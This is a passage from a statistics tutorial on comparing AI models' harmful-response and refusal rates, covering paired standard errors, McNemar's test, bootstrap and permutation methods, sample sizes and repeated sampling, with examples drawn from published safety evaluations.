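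How much power pairing adds depends on how strongly the two models' results correlate across prompts. If the correlation is zero, the paired and unpaired standard errors are the same, so pairing loses no power. The paired analysis is the correct one whenever both models have answered the same prompts, and a smaller p-value from the unpaired analysis does not justify switching to it.

### The ceiling on correlation

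Two models with different failure rates cannot fail on exactly the same prompts, so their correlation cannot reach 1. It is highest when the failures are nested, meaning that every failure of the safer model is also a failure of the other one. If the new model has the lower rate, the ceiling is

φ_max = √( p₂(1 − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₂)) )

For failure rates of 5.0% and 2.5%, the highest possible correlation is 0.70, so the 0.55 in Table One is quite high. If the new version had failed only on prompts that the old version also failed, every discordant pair would have been an improvement, and the discordance rate would have equalled the net difference.

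In real data, the ceiling on the correlation between two models' results can vary widely. Stanford's AIMS Lab publishes response matrices, which are tables of every model's result on every prompt. Its *Do-Not-Answer* matrix covers six older models and 938 prompts that a model should refuse. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 2.4% of the prompts and GPT-3.5 to 1.5%, so their correlation could be at most 0.79. For Llama 2 (0.3%) and ChatGLM2 (9.1%), the maximum is 0.17.

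At these ceilings, pairing would remove about 77% of the variance for the first two models but only about 6% for the other two. The small reduction for the second pair matters less because a difference of nearly nine points on 938 prompts is obvious without pairing. Pairing can help most when two models have similar rates, which is also when their difference is hardest to detect.

### Wang's rule from correctness tests

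How strongly do models' results correlate in practice? Wang, a researcher at Meta, took question-by-question results from many evaluations and calculated the paired standard error for every pair of models, more than 100,000 pairs in all. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and Wang has since revised it. For most evaluations, the paired standard error turned out to be close to the standard error of one model's own score:

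SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A)

For models with similar scores, this means that pairing removes about half the variance, so the correlation must be about 0.5.

Wang explains the pattern with a simple theoretical model. Suppose that two models have the same probability of answering any given question correctly, and that most questions are either very easy or very hard for both. (The probabilities follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the models' average score.) Half of the variance in each model's results then comes from differences between questions, which the models share, and half comes from independent randomness in their answers, so the correlation between their results is one half.

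With this rule, a reader can estimate the error on a comparison from only one model's score and the number of questions. But Wang notes that all the data come from tests of correctness, such as mathematics and programming, and that the findings may not carry over to other evaluations. Even among correctness tests, multiple-choice tests where models score little better than guessing are an exception, because their noise is closer to what independent models would produce.

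The counts in *Scam2Prompt* allow a small check of Wang's rule on safety data. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both produced malicious code on 87 prompts, and their correlation is 0.25. Their paired standard error is 1.25 percentage points, larger than either model's own (1.12 for GPT-5 and 0.90 for Gemini). Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek both produced malicious code on 543 prompts, and their correlation is 0.74. Their paired standard error is 0.96 points, well below the roughly 1.34 points for each model alone. Wang's rule would understate the standard error for the first pair and overstate it for the second. These are only two pairs of models on one unusual list of prompts, but they suggest that counting the discordant pairs is more reliable than using the rule.

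### Correlations on safety prompts

Few safety papers report item-level correlations, although much of the data exists. Stanford's matrix for XSTest, the over-refusal test by Röttger and colleagues, covers 81 models and all 450 prompts. AIMS's *HarmBench* matrix covers 81 models and 400 harmful requests. The individual results for both are public, so anyone could calculate a correlation for each of the 3,240 pairs of models in each matrix.

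The lab also fitted a Rasch model to the XSTest matrix. A Rasch model gives each language model one ability score and each prompt one difficulty score, and predicts each result from the difference between them. On held-out results, the fitted model ranked a randomly chosen correct result above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 90% of the time. This is consistent with the same prompts being hard for many language models, but it does not measure correlation, because some of the predictive success comes from differences in the language models' overall ability.

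*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Mishra and colleagues gave the same 6,000 prompts, about half of them malicious, to seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. An automatic grader found 1,535 harmful answers, concentrated on 509 prompts. On 159 of those prompts only one model failed, and on 18 all seven did. Mishra and colleagues emphasise how few prompts made every model fail, and conclude that failures depend on the model.

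The same counts also imply an average correlation of roughly 0.45 to 0.6 between pairs of models, close to Wang's figure for correctness tests. A typical pair shared more than 100 failures, compared with about 8 if failures had been independent. Failures probably overlap more than this average among models from one family, since on 43 prompts all three Gemma models failed and no other model did.

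Models' refusals also overlap. *FalseReject* (2025), a study of over-refusal, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, while GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. The correlation also depends on each model's refusal rate, but it can't exceed √(0.67 × 0.77), or about 0.72. For some other models, including DeepSeek-V3, the overlap was above 80%, which suggests that their refusals are largely a subset of other models' refusals. This is close to the nested case, where pairing helps most.

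Even models that look equally safe can disagree on many prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models on about 5,000 items, most about refusals and the rest about truthfulness. They identified 41 pairs of models whose abilities were too similar to distinguish with a 40-item test. More than half of these pairs were snapshots or size variants from one developer. The median pair still disagreed on 1,052 items, or about 21%. At that discordance rate, a test with 400 prompts would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models only if the difference was at least 6.4 percentage points.

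For successive versions of a model, the correlation may depend on how much of the old model the new one keeps. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to small pretrained models from the earlier DataDecide project. They ran about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on the resulting 150 models and recorded how often each model failed to refuse. They corrected the correlations for the remaining randomness.

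Failure rates across prompts correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run (the long first stage of training on general text) and differed only in the order of their later training examples. The correlation was 0.811 between models pretrained separately on the same data with different random seeds, and 0.779 when the pretraining data also differed.

An update that adds safety training to an existing base model may therefore share more of its failures with the previous version than an update built on a new base. But a correlation of 0.984 is surely too high to expect from a real update. Developers change the content of the safety training as well as its order, the models in the experiment had only a billion parameters, and single answers correlate less strongly than averages over 20 answers.

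### How many prompts a comparison needs

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the power of eight evaluation suites to detect a new model halving a 1% harm rate. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect the improvement 22.6% of the time, and HarmBench, with 400, would do so 18.7% of the time. These figures match a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. With a two-sided test, the power would be about 15% for AdvBench and 13% for HarmBench.

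Kaur estimates that each model would have to answer 4,670 prompts for a two-sided test to reach 80% power. Checking a single model takes far fewer prompts. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 299 prompts. Kaur points out that a benchmark can be large enough to put an upper bound on one model's harm rate and still be much too small to compare two models.

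Kaur's calculation treats the two models' answers as independent samples. For a paired design, the standard formula replaces the two separate variances with the discordance rate:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / D²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 is for 80% power. With these values, n is about 7.85 × d/D². A slightly more exact version uses d − D² in place of d, but this hardly changes the answer when differences are small. For a given net difference, doubling the discordance rate doubles the number of prompts needed. A study would need about 440 prompts for 80% power if the true shares were those in Table One, and about 880 if they were those in Table Two.

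For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the number depends on how many of the new model's failures the old model shares.

| Share of the new model's failures that were also old failures | Correlation | Discordance rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.71 | 0.50% | 1,570 |
| 80%, as in Table One | 0.56 | 0.70% | 2,200 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 1.00% | 3,140 |
| 10%, as in Table Two | 0.06 | 1.40% | 4,400 |
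| 1% (independent failures) | 0 | 1.49% | 4,680 |

When failures are independent, the total returns to almost exactly Kaur's figure, as expected. Even then, the paired design has a practical advantage, because both models can use the same 4,680 prompts instead of needing a second set. At the other extreme, perfect nesting cuts the requirement by two thirds, but few real updates will reach this best case. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models' results changed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items when the models were asked again, even at temperature zero, so two copies of one model would not have perfectly nested failures.

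The formula uses a normal approximation, which needs a reasonable number of discordant pairs. With 1,570 prompts and perfect nesting, we would expect about eight, all in the new model's favour. The exact version of McNemar's test needs at least six to reach significance, and the chance of getting six or more is about 79%, so the formula works well enough here.

Even with pairing, AdvBench's 520 prompts are too few to reliably detect a change from 1% to 0.5%. With perfect nesting, they would produce only 2.6 discordant pairs on average, and the chance of getting the six or more needed for significance in the exact McNemar test is about 5%. The chi-square version needs only four and would detect the change about 26% of the time, but its p-values are unreliable with so few pairs.

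If the number of prompts is already fixed, an analyst can turn the formula round to find the smallest difference that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting:

D = 2.80 × √(d/n)

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this to methods for answering questions about videos. In one comparison, two methods differed on 35 of 200 questions, 18 in one direction and 17 in the other, so the smallest detectable difference was 8.3 percentage points. That comparison had little chance of detecting an improvement of three or four points. In other comparisons, the methods differed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. A gain of 3.0 points in one of these was better evidence than a gain of 3.5 points between methods that differed more often.

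The smallest detectable difference is larger than the threshold for significance because it allows for the chance that a study observes a smaller difference than the true one. With 35 discordant pairs in 200, an observed difference of about 5.8 points would be significant.

Planning is difficult mainly because the discordance rate isn't known in advance. It can't be lower than the net difference or higher than the sum of the two failure rates, so the example above could require anywhere from 1,570 to about 4,710 prompts. The disagreement between the previous two versions gives a rough estimate. It is better to run a first batch of prompts and count the discordant pairs without looking at which model did better, so that the result can't influence the decision to continue. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) develops a two-stage procedure like this for medical trials, where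 power also depends on both the discordance rate and the difference between treatments.

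## The paired bootstrap and permutation tests

The paired standard error and McNemar's test come from formulas, but an analyst can also estimate the uncertainty of a net difference by simulation, using only the results already collected. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, redraws the set of prompts many times and gives an interval. The permutation test shuffles the two models' labels many times and gives a p-value. Both can handle scores other than yes/no outcomes, but neither works well in every case.

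### Redrawing the prompts

The bootstrap treats the tested prompts as a stand-in for the population they came from. Drawing a new set from them imitates what another study might have found. For two models and n prompts, the paired version works like this:

1. Draw n prompts at random from the original n, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, keep both models' outcomes.
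3. Calculate the difference between the two models' rates on the new set.
4. Repeat the first three steps about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 differences and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

For Table One, this gives an interval of about 0.75 to 4.5 percentage points, close to the formula's 0.7 to 4.3. The limits move in steps of 0.25 points because each prompt is one of 400. The upper limit is near the boundary between two steps, so some runs of the simulation will give 4.25 instead. For Table Two, the interval is about 0 to 5 points.

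The same redraws can produce a p-value. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, computes the share of redrawn differences at or below zero and the share at or above zero, then doubles the smaller share. For the data in Table One, this gives about 0.006, about half the exact McNemar p-value of 0.013.

More redraws reduce only the noise of the simulation. A million redraws of 30 prompts would still contain only the information in those 30 prompts. In *ObjexMT*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can work out the hidden aim of a jailbreak spread over several messages. They used 10,000 redraws because that measures tail probabilities in steps of 0.0001.

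A common mistake is to draw separate sets of prompts for the old and new models, which discards the correlation between their results. In Table One, this raises the standard error from 0.93 to 1.34 points, the same as in an unpaired analysis, and widens the interval to about 0 to 5.25. Table Two would give the same result, because separate draws don't preserve which failures the models share.

Some researchers ignore the pairing on purpose. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), which compares models on a drone benchmark, treats the runs as independent in several comparisons and describes the wider intervals that result as the cautious choice. Ignoring the pairing is cautious only if the models tend to succeed on the same questions. If their results are negatively correlated, as with the strict and permissive models described earlier, it makes the interval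 too narrow.

### Swapping the labels

The permutation test starts from the null hypothesis that the two models are interchangeable on every prompt. If so, swapping their labels on a prompt would be harmless. The analyst tosses a virtual coin for each prompt, swaps the two outcomes if it lands heads, and recalculates the difference. After many rounds, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled differences at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of rounds)

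where "at least as large" ignores the sign. The added ones prevent a p-value of zero, which, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, no finite number of rounds can justify.

Swapping two labels reverses the sign of the difference on that prompt, so statisticians also call this a sign-flip test. *Multiple testing* (2026) traces it to Ronald Fisher, who applied it to Charles Darwin's measurements of paired maize plants. Darwin had 15 pairs, which allow 2¹⁵ (32,768) patterns of signs, few enough for a computer to check every one instead of sampling at random. Chandrahas's library does this for up to 12 items. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) presents an efficient exact method for larger datasets. On one common dataset, it ran ten times faster than 20,000 random shuffles.

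For yes/no outcomes, the permutation test is equivalent to the exact McNemar test. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out the reasoning. A swap changes nothing in a concordant pair, but in a discordant pair it turns "old model only" into "new model only" or the reverse, with equal probability. The shuffled difference therefore depends only on the number of heads in m fair coin tosses, which follows the binomial distribution used in McNemar's test. In Table One, the 14 discordant pairs allow 16,384 patterns, and 212 of them are at least as lopsided as 12 to 2, which gives the exact p-value of 0.013. Reporting both tests on the same yes/no data adds no evidence.

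For graded scores, the test's guarantee also relies on the differences being symmetric around zero, so that a gap of any size is as likely to favour one model as the other. Equal failure rates ensure this when outcomes are yes/no. With severity scores, however, a new model could be slightly safer on most prompts and much worse on a few, and still have the same average as the old one. The test is then only approximate, but becomes more accurate as the number of prompts grows.

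The number of units limits how small the p-value can be, just as the number of discordant pairs does in the exact McNemar test. With k units and every pattern counted, the p-value cannot fall below 2/2ᵏ. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) compares conditions on eight subsets of its data, so its minimum is 2/256, or 0.008.

### An example with scenario scores

*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) measured how much dangerous biomedical detail five AI systems reveal. It used 480 prompts, made by presenting each of 24 scenarios in 20 ways, such as a section of an academic paper or a role-play. An automatic grader placed each answer on a four-level scale from refusal to a workable procedure. The main safety rate, the share of answers with specific technical detail or worse, ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 64.0% for Qwen 3.7 Max.

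Twenty versions of one scenario are not independent, so Zhu and colleagues gave each system one score per scenario, the share of the 20 answers that revealed such detail. Each pair of systems then had 24 differences, and the permutation test flipped their signs, with about 16.8 million possible patterns. They computed the intervals with a bootstrap that resampled whole scenarios.

GPT-5.6-Sol revealed detail 15.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and pairing made the estimate of this difference more precise. The published intervals imply a standard error of 5.3 points for the paired difference, compared with about 7.4 if the two systems' scores were independent.

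Comparing every pair of five systems takes ten tests, so Zhu and colleagues applied the Holm correction. It multiplies the smallest of the ten p-values by ten, the next smallest by nine and so on, raising any adjusted value that would fall below the previous one to match it. It gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction but misses fewer real differences. Nine of the ten comparisons remained significant.

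The exception was Gemini against DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini's rate was 12.5 points lower, and the interval for the difference, −24.0 to −0.4, excludes zero, but the adjusted p-value was 0.056. The Holm correction didn't cause this mismatch, even though the interval isn't adjusted for the ten comparisons. Holm multiplies the largest p-value by one, and this was the largest, so the correction left it unchanged.

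The more likely cause is the small number of scenarios. With only 24, a percentile bootstrap interval for an average is about 7% narrower than the interval from a t-test, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from few observations. A t-test based on the published interval would also give a p-value just above 0.05. The permutation test is probably the better guide here, and the difference is borderline.

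### Whether the bootstrap is needed

Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary for language-model evaluations unless the sampling scheme or the quantity being estimated is complicated. Miller argues that with many questions, the ordinary standard error works for any score with a finite variance. Many evaluators still use the bootstrap routinely, including in OpenAI's evaluation framework.

For a difference in rates, there is a strong argument for using the formula instead of the bootstrap. As the number of redraws grows, the standard deviation of the redrawn differences approaches the paired standard error, √((d − D²)/n). A bootstrap with 10,000 rounds therefore approximates a number that the formula gives directly.

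*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the bootstrap with four versions of McNemar's test on simulated yes/no data designed to give 80% power. Median power was 79% for the bootstrap, the chi-square version and the mid-p version, and about three percentage points lower for the exact and continuity-corrected versions. The paper recommends a formula for yes/no results and the bootstrap for graded ones.

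The case for the bootstrap is stronger when the result isn't a simple difference in rates:

- **Severity scores.** A few extreme answers can make the distribution of differences lopsided. A percentile interval can be lopsided too, whereas the ordinary formula always extends equally far in both directions.
- **Ratios.** A developer may want to report that the harmful-response rate halved. A ratio of two rates is not an average of prompt-by-prompt results, so the paired standard error does not apply to it directly. The bootstrap only has to recalculate the ratio on each redraw. The same goes for the F1 score, which combines two error measures and often appears in tests of classifiers.
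- **Pooled benchmarks.** If a result combines several prompt sets, the analyst can redraw within each set to keep its share fixed. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) does this with F1 scores for models that screen research papers, because the reviews it pools differ greatly in size.

Formulas often exist even in these cases, and Miller's objection is partly about effort. A severity score averaged over a thousand prompts rarely needs a bootstrap, but a ratio needs a separate derivation, in which an analyst can easily make a mistake that the bootstrap would avoid.

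### Where the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap can resample only the prompts in the study. Suppose two models answer 400 prompts and disagree on four, with only the old model failing each time. No resample can contain a prompt on which only the new model fails, so the difference in failure rates (old minus new) is never negative. It is zero only when all four of those prompts are left out, which happens in 1.8% of resamples. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.25 to 2.0 percentage points and excludes zero, even though the exact p-value is 0.125.

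*Lost in the Request* switches to the exact McNemar test for this reason. On one of its datasets, a typical comparison had 18 discordant pairs, and 20 of the 114 comparisons had fewer than ten. The paper warns that a bootstrap over all the items would treat a handful of such pairs as a stable average. This warning applies to safety testing even when there are many prompts, because two models that rarely fail will rarely disagree.

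The bootstrap fails completely when the observed rate is exactly 0% or 100%. *SomaliBench Eval* gave four open-weight models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B refused every English request. Every resample of 100 refusals is also 100 refusals, so the bootstrap interval is a single point at 100%, and Wilson intervals replace it.

The paired bootstrap still works for the gap between languages, because Llama's results differed between the two. It refused 93 requests only in English and none only in Somali, and the interval for the gap is 88 to 98 percentage points. Llama complied with 12 of the Somali requests, and 81 of its answers were too incoherent or off-topic to classify, so the gap doesn't mean that it gave 93 harmful answers. If a model had refused the same requests in both languages, the bootstrap interval would have had zero width,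 a problem that Newcombe's interval avoids.

Short lists of prompts cause problems at any failure rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results follow a normal curve, were too narrow. For a single model answering 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and shorter tests did worse. Bootstrap intervals also fell well short of their nominal level. When two models answered the same questions, every non-Bayesian method they tried performed badly on small samples.

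For paired data, Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian interval. Its prior, the assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data, makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely for each model and favours positive correlations. A computer draws 10,000 combinations of two rates and a correlation from this prior and weights each by how probable it would make the observed four-cell table. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted differences between the two rates. The same weighted draws give the probability that one model is safer than the other.

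Their main simulations favour this method somewhat, because the true rates came from the prior it assumes. In further simulations with other assumptions, it generally did no worse than the normal approximation. The prior also treats a 50% failure rate as no less likely than 1%, which is an odd fit for a well-tested safety model, though this matters less as the number of prompts grows. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that Newcombe's intervals for unpaired comparisons are better than the normal approximation, but consider them harder to implement. Newcombe's and Tango's paired intervals are good options for anyone who prefers not to choose a prior.

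Permutation tests work better with small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on small simulated and real evaluations. Of the resampling methods, only the permutation test and the smooth bootstrap kept the false positive rate near or below the intended level throughout. The smooth bootstrap adds a little random noise to each redraw. For yes/no pairs, the paper chose the mid-p version of McNemar's test.

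### When the interval and the p-value disagree

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used a bootstrap and an exact test to study whether reasoning before answering makes models less safe. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with this "thinking" on or off, so each model can be compared with itself. The audit covered four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and 1,636 harmful prompts from the AILuminate and SORRY-Bench benchmarks. Each model answered each prompt once in each mode, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the final answers as safe or unsafe.

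For the paired analysis, Latif and colleagues kept only the prompts with a recorded answer in both modes. They resampled these prompts 20,000 times within each benchmark, and also ran an exact McNemar test on the discordant pairs.

| Qwen3 size | Pairs | Rise in harmful-response rate with thinking on (points) | 95% bootstrap interval | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1,607 | 6.16 | 3.86 to 8.40 | below 0.001 |
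| 1.7B | 1,624 | 9.24 | 7.08 to 11.39 | below 0.001 |
| 4B | 1,604 | 3.18 | 1.50 to 4.86 | below 0.001 |
| 8B | 1,626 | 1.72 | 0.06 to 3.44 | 0.0535 |

At the three smaller sizes, both methods indicate that thinking raised the harmful-response rate. At 8B, the interval excludes zero, but the p-value is above 0.05. The interval's lower limit is only 0.06 percentage points, which corresponds to one prompt out of 1,626.

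The published figures imply 196 discordant pairs at this size, 112 with a harmful answer only when thinking was on and 84 only when it was off. A set of 196 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly 5.35% of the time, which is the exact test's p-value. At the 5% level, the test's false-positive rate never exceeds 5% and is usually lower because counts are whole numbers. The bootstrap estimates how large the increase might be on similar prompts, and its interval is meant to contain the true value about 95% of the time, though this isn't guaranteed. So the evidence can fall short of the exact test's strict standard even when nearly all the most plausible values in the bootstrap interval are increases.

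Whether a method uses simulation or a formula has little effect on whether the difference is significant at the 0.05 level. For a split of 112 to 84, the chi-square and mid-p versions of McNemar's test both give a p-value of about 0.046, so the difference is significant, as it is with the bootstrap. Only the methods that sacrifice some power to guarantee their error rate give a non-significant result.

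Neither answer makes the 8B result strong, because it was one of six such comparisons in the audit and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0083. The evidence is much clearer when the visible reasoning counts as well as the final answer. On that measure, thinking raised the 8B model's rate by 5.2 points (interval 3.4 to 7.0, p < 10⁻⁷).

Latif and colleagues report both the interval and the p-value, so readers can see how close the result is. An analyst who reported only one could choose whichever gave the preferred answer. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) prevents this by requiring both tests: a researcher may call an improvement significant only if the whole bootstrap interval is above zero and a permutation test gives a p-value below 0.05. This rule is sensible when a developer wants to announce a safer model. It is less suitable for detecting harm, because the increase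 at 8B would not count as significant under the same standard, and a safety team may prefer a false alarm to a missed deterioration.

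## What counts as one observation: repeated answers, related prompts and missing pairs

The tests described so far assume that every prompt supplies one complete pair of outcomes, independent of the others. Real evaluations often break this assumption because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, test sets contain several versions of one request, and some answers are missing.

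### A model compared with itself

Suppose an analyst runs one model twice on the same 400 harmful prompts. The model never gives a harmful answer on 360 of them and gives one half the time on the other 40, so its harmful-response rate is 5%. The two runs will disagree on about half of those 40 prompts, producing about 20 discordant pairs. That is more than the 14 in Table One, even though both runs use the same model.

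McNemar's test remains valid when a model's answers to the same prompt vary between runs. With one answer per prompt, its null hypothesis is that the two models have the same average probability of failure over the population of prompts. Under that hypothesis, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, so the test gives no more false positives than usual. It does not test whether the probability of failure on any particular prompt has changed. The earlier description of Table One, in which the new version fixes 12 old failures and introduces 2, is accurate only if both models answer consistently. Otherwise, the old version might have handled some of those 12 prompts safely on a second run.

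Two runs of the same model can disagree on a prompt, so a claim that an update changed the outcome on 14 prompts needs a same-model baseline, which is the discordance rate between two runs of one model. If a model fails on prompt i with probability pᵢ, two runs disagree on that prompt with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the baseline is the average of this over all prompts. If f of the K stored answers to a prompt are failures, 2f(K − f)/(K(K − 1)) estimates the probability of disagreement on that prompt. This formula compares each answer only with the other answers. Wang points out that using the same answers for both sides of the comparison, which also pairs each answer with itself, makes the estimate too low.

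If the new model fails on prompt i with probability qᵢ, the expected discordance rate between the two models is

discordance rate = average of the two same-model baselines + average of (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The last term measures how much the failure probabilities really changed. Changes in opposite directions cancel in the net difference but not here.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared the differences between a model and its compressed copy with the differences between two runs of the original. Quantization to 4 bits rounds each of a model's weights to one of sixteen values, so that the model fits on a laptop or phone. In one experiment, Kaya gave small chat models 562 harmful requests, along with the first eight tokens (word fragments) of a compliant reply for the models to continue. With random sampling, the original Llama-3.2-3B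 and its 4-bit copy had different outcomes on 19.4% of prompts. Two runs of the original differed on 18.9%, so random sampling alone could account for nearly all of the difference between the original and the copy.

For Qwen2.5-3B, the original and the copy disagreed on 18.1% of prompts, while two runs of the original disagreed on 15.1%. Most of the difference is probably because the copy answers less consistently from run to run. Kaya's figures imply that two runs of the copy would disagree on about 20.6% of prompts, and the average of the two same-model rates would then be close to 18%.

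A high discordance rate is also a poor indicator of whether the failure rate has changed. When Kaya turned random sampling off, the 4-bit Llama differed from the original on 18.5% of the forced-start prompts, but the 104 discordant pairs split evenly, 52 each way. On 400 jailbreak prompts with no forced start, the discordance rate was 16.8%, but only the original complied in 54 of the discordant pairs and only the 4-bit copy in 13. Overall, the copy complied with 34.8% of these prompts and the original with 45.0% (p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁷).

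Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had this effect, using six more copies of Llama with random errors in their weights. These errors were either the real rounding errors shuffled or new ones drawn with the same overall size. On average, the copies' compliance rate was only 1.1 points below the original's (interval −4.0 to 1.8), so the ten-point drop depended on the specific rounding errors.

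Individual random copies, however, shifted by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, and three of the six had 95% intervals that excluded zero. A paired test can therefore correctly find that two models differ even when the difference has little to do with the change a developer meant to study. If a developer trains one model with a new safety method and one without it, the test compares only those two models, no matter how many prompts they answer. A claim about the method itself requires several training runs, with each run counted as one observation.

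### Prompt-sampling and answer-sampling variation

Miller separates the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. If both models answer each of n prompts K times and the analyst averages the answers, the standard error of the net difference is

SE = √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n)

Here ω² is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the two models' failure probabilities. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a single answer from each model to a given prompt, averaged across prompts. For yes/no outcomes, σ_A² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is half of the model's same-model baseline. Adding prompts shrinks every term, including ω²'s, whereas collecting more answers per prompt shrinks only the σ² terms.

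Miller's example has 198 questions, with ω² = 1/9 and both σ² terms equal to 1/6. Raising K from 1 to 10 cuts the smallest difference the study has an 80% chance of detecting from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The 1/9 comes from the slip described earlier. With the correct value of 1/12, the detectable difference falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, and unlimited answers per question would lower it only to 5.7.

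Ten answers to each of 198 prompts make 1,980 answers from each model. If the developer instead collected one answer to each of 1,980 different prompts, the detectable difference would be 4.1 points. For a fixed number of answers, new prompts are always at least as good as repeats for estimating a difference in rates. Repeats make sense when good prompts are scarce, or when a safety team wants to know how often a model fails on a particular prompt.

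Repeated answers help more when answer-sampling variation is larger than prompt-sampling variation. Wang measured both in paired comparisons on tests of correctness and found that answer-sampling variation was usually larger at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from prompt sampling was typically less than half of that from answer sampling. This is expected because pairing reduces only the prompt-sampling part. On the programming test HumanEval, Wang estimates that averaging over repeated answers would reduce the difference needed for significance from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

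The temperature affects whether more of the variation comes from sampling answers or sampling prompts. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer sampling contributed more at temperature 0.8 and prompt sampling contributed more at 0.2, though the total variation hardly changed.

Wang had no safety data, but Kaya's forced-start experiment gives a similar result. For Llama and its 4-bit copy, the two answer-sampling variances were 0.091 and 0.101. They sum to 0.192, and the total variance of the difference was about 0.194, so almost all of the variation would disappear if the models answered each prompt enough times. This is an extreme case because the copy differs from the original only by rounding, and the forced start leaves many replies on the border between complying and refusing. A real update would probably have a larger ω².

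A developer can estimate the three variances by running both models several times on a pilot set of prompts. With only a few answers per prompt, the variance of the prompt averages includes some answer-sampling variation, which the analyst needs to subtract. When Wang tried this with five answers per question on MATH500, the uncorrected estimate of prompt-sampling variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

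### Averages, majority votes and worst cases

When a model answers a prompt several times, the analyst has to combine the answers into one score. An average keeps the share of answers that failed, while a majority vote records a failure only if more than half of them did. Majority votes are yes/no outcomes, so McNemar's test still applies. Averages need the paired standard error or a permutation test.

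These choices can reverse a comparison, as in this invented example with 400 prompts.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which the model sometimes fails | 50 | 20 |
| Probability of failure on each of those prompts | 40% | 60% |
| Average harmful-response rate | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Harmful-response rate by majority vote, with many answers | 0% | 5.0% |
| Prompts with at least one failure expected in ten answers | 12.4% | 5.0% |

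The new model is safer on average but looks worse by majority vote, because the vote counts a 40% chance of a harmful answer as no failure.

Voting is more reasonable on tests of correctness. In Wang's example, one model answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another 90%. If a product can ask the model repeatedly and return the most common answer, both will score 100%, and the difference in their averages no longer matters. But a chatbot usually gives the user its first answer, so the average rate better measures what users see.

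The last row of the table is more relevant to someone who keeps trying until the model complies. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected 20 answers to each of 876 harmful prompts from four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Where a model fully complied at least once, it took a median of about two attempts to get a compliant answer.

Larsen mainly wanted to know whether one answer is enough to judge a prompt. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and an automatic grader labelled each answer a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. The majority label of three answers matched it 95.1% of the time, rising to 97.8%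 with ten answers.

Larsen concludes that single-answer evaluations are unreliable and recommends at least three answers per prompt. That is good advice for anyone who needs to judge individual prompts, such as a team choosing which failures to fix. It is less compelling for estimating the average failure rate, because one answer per prompt already gives an unbiased estimate, and the usual standard error includes the variation from sampling answers.

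Some of the instability also comes from the choice of labels. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Instability also varied by type of request. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen classed a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

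### Whether temperature zero solves the problem

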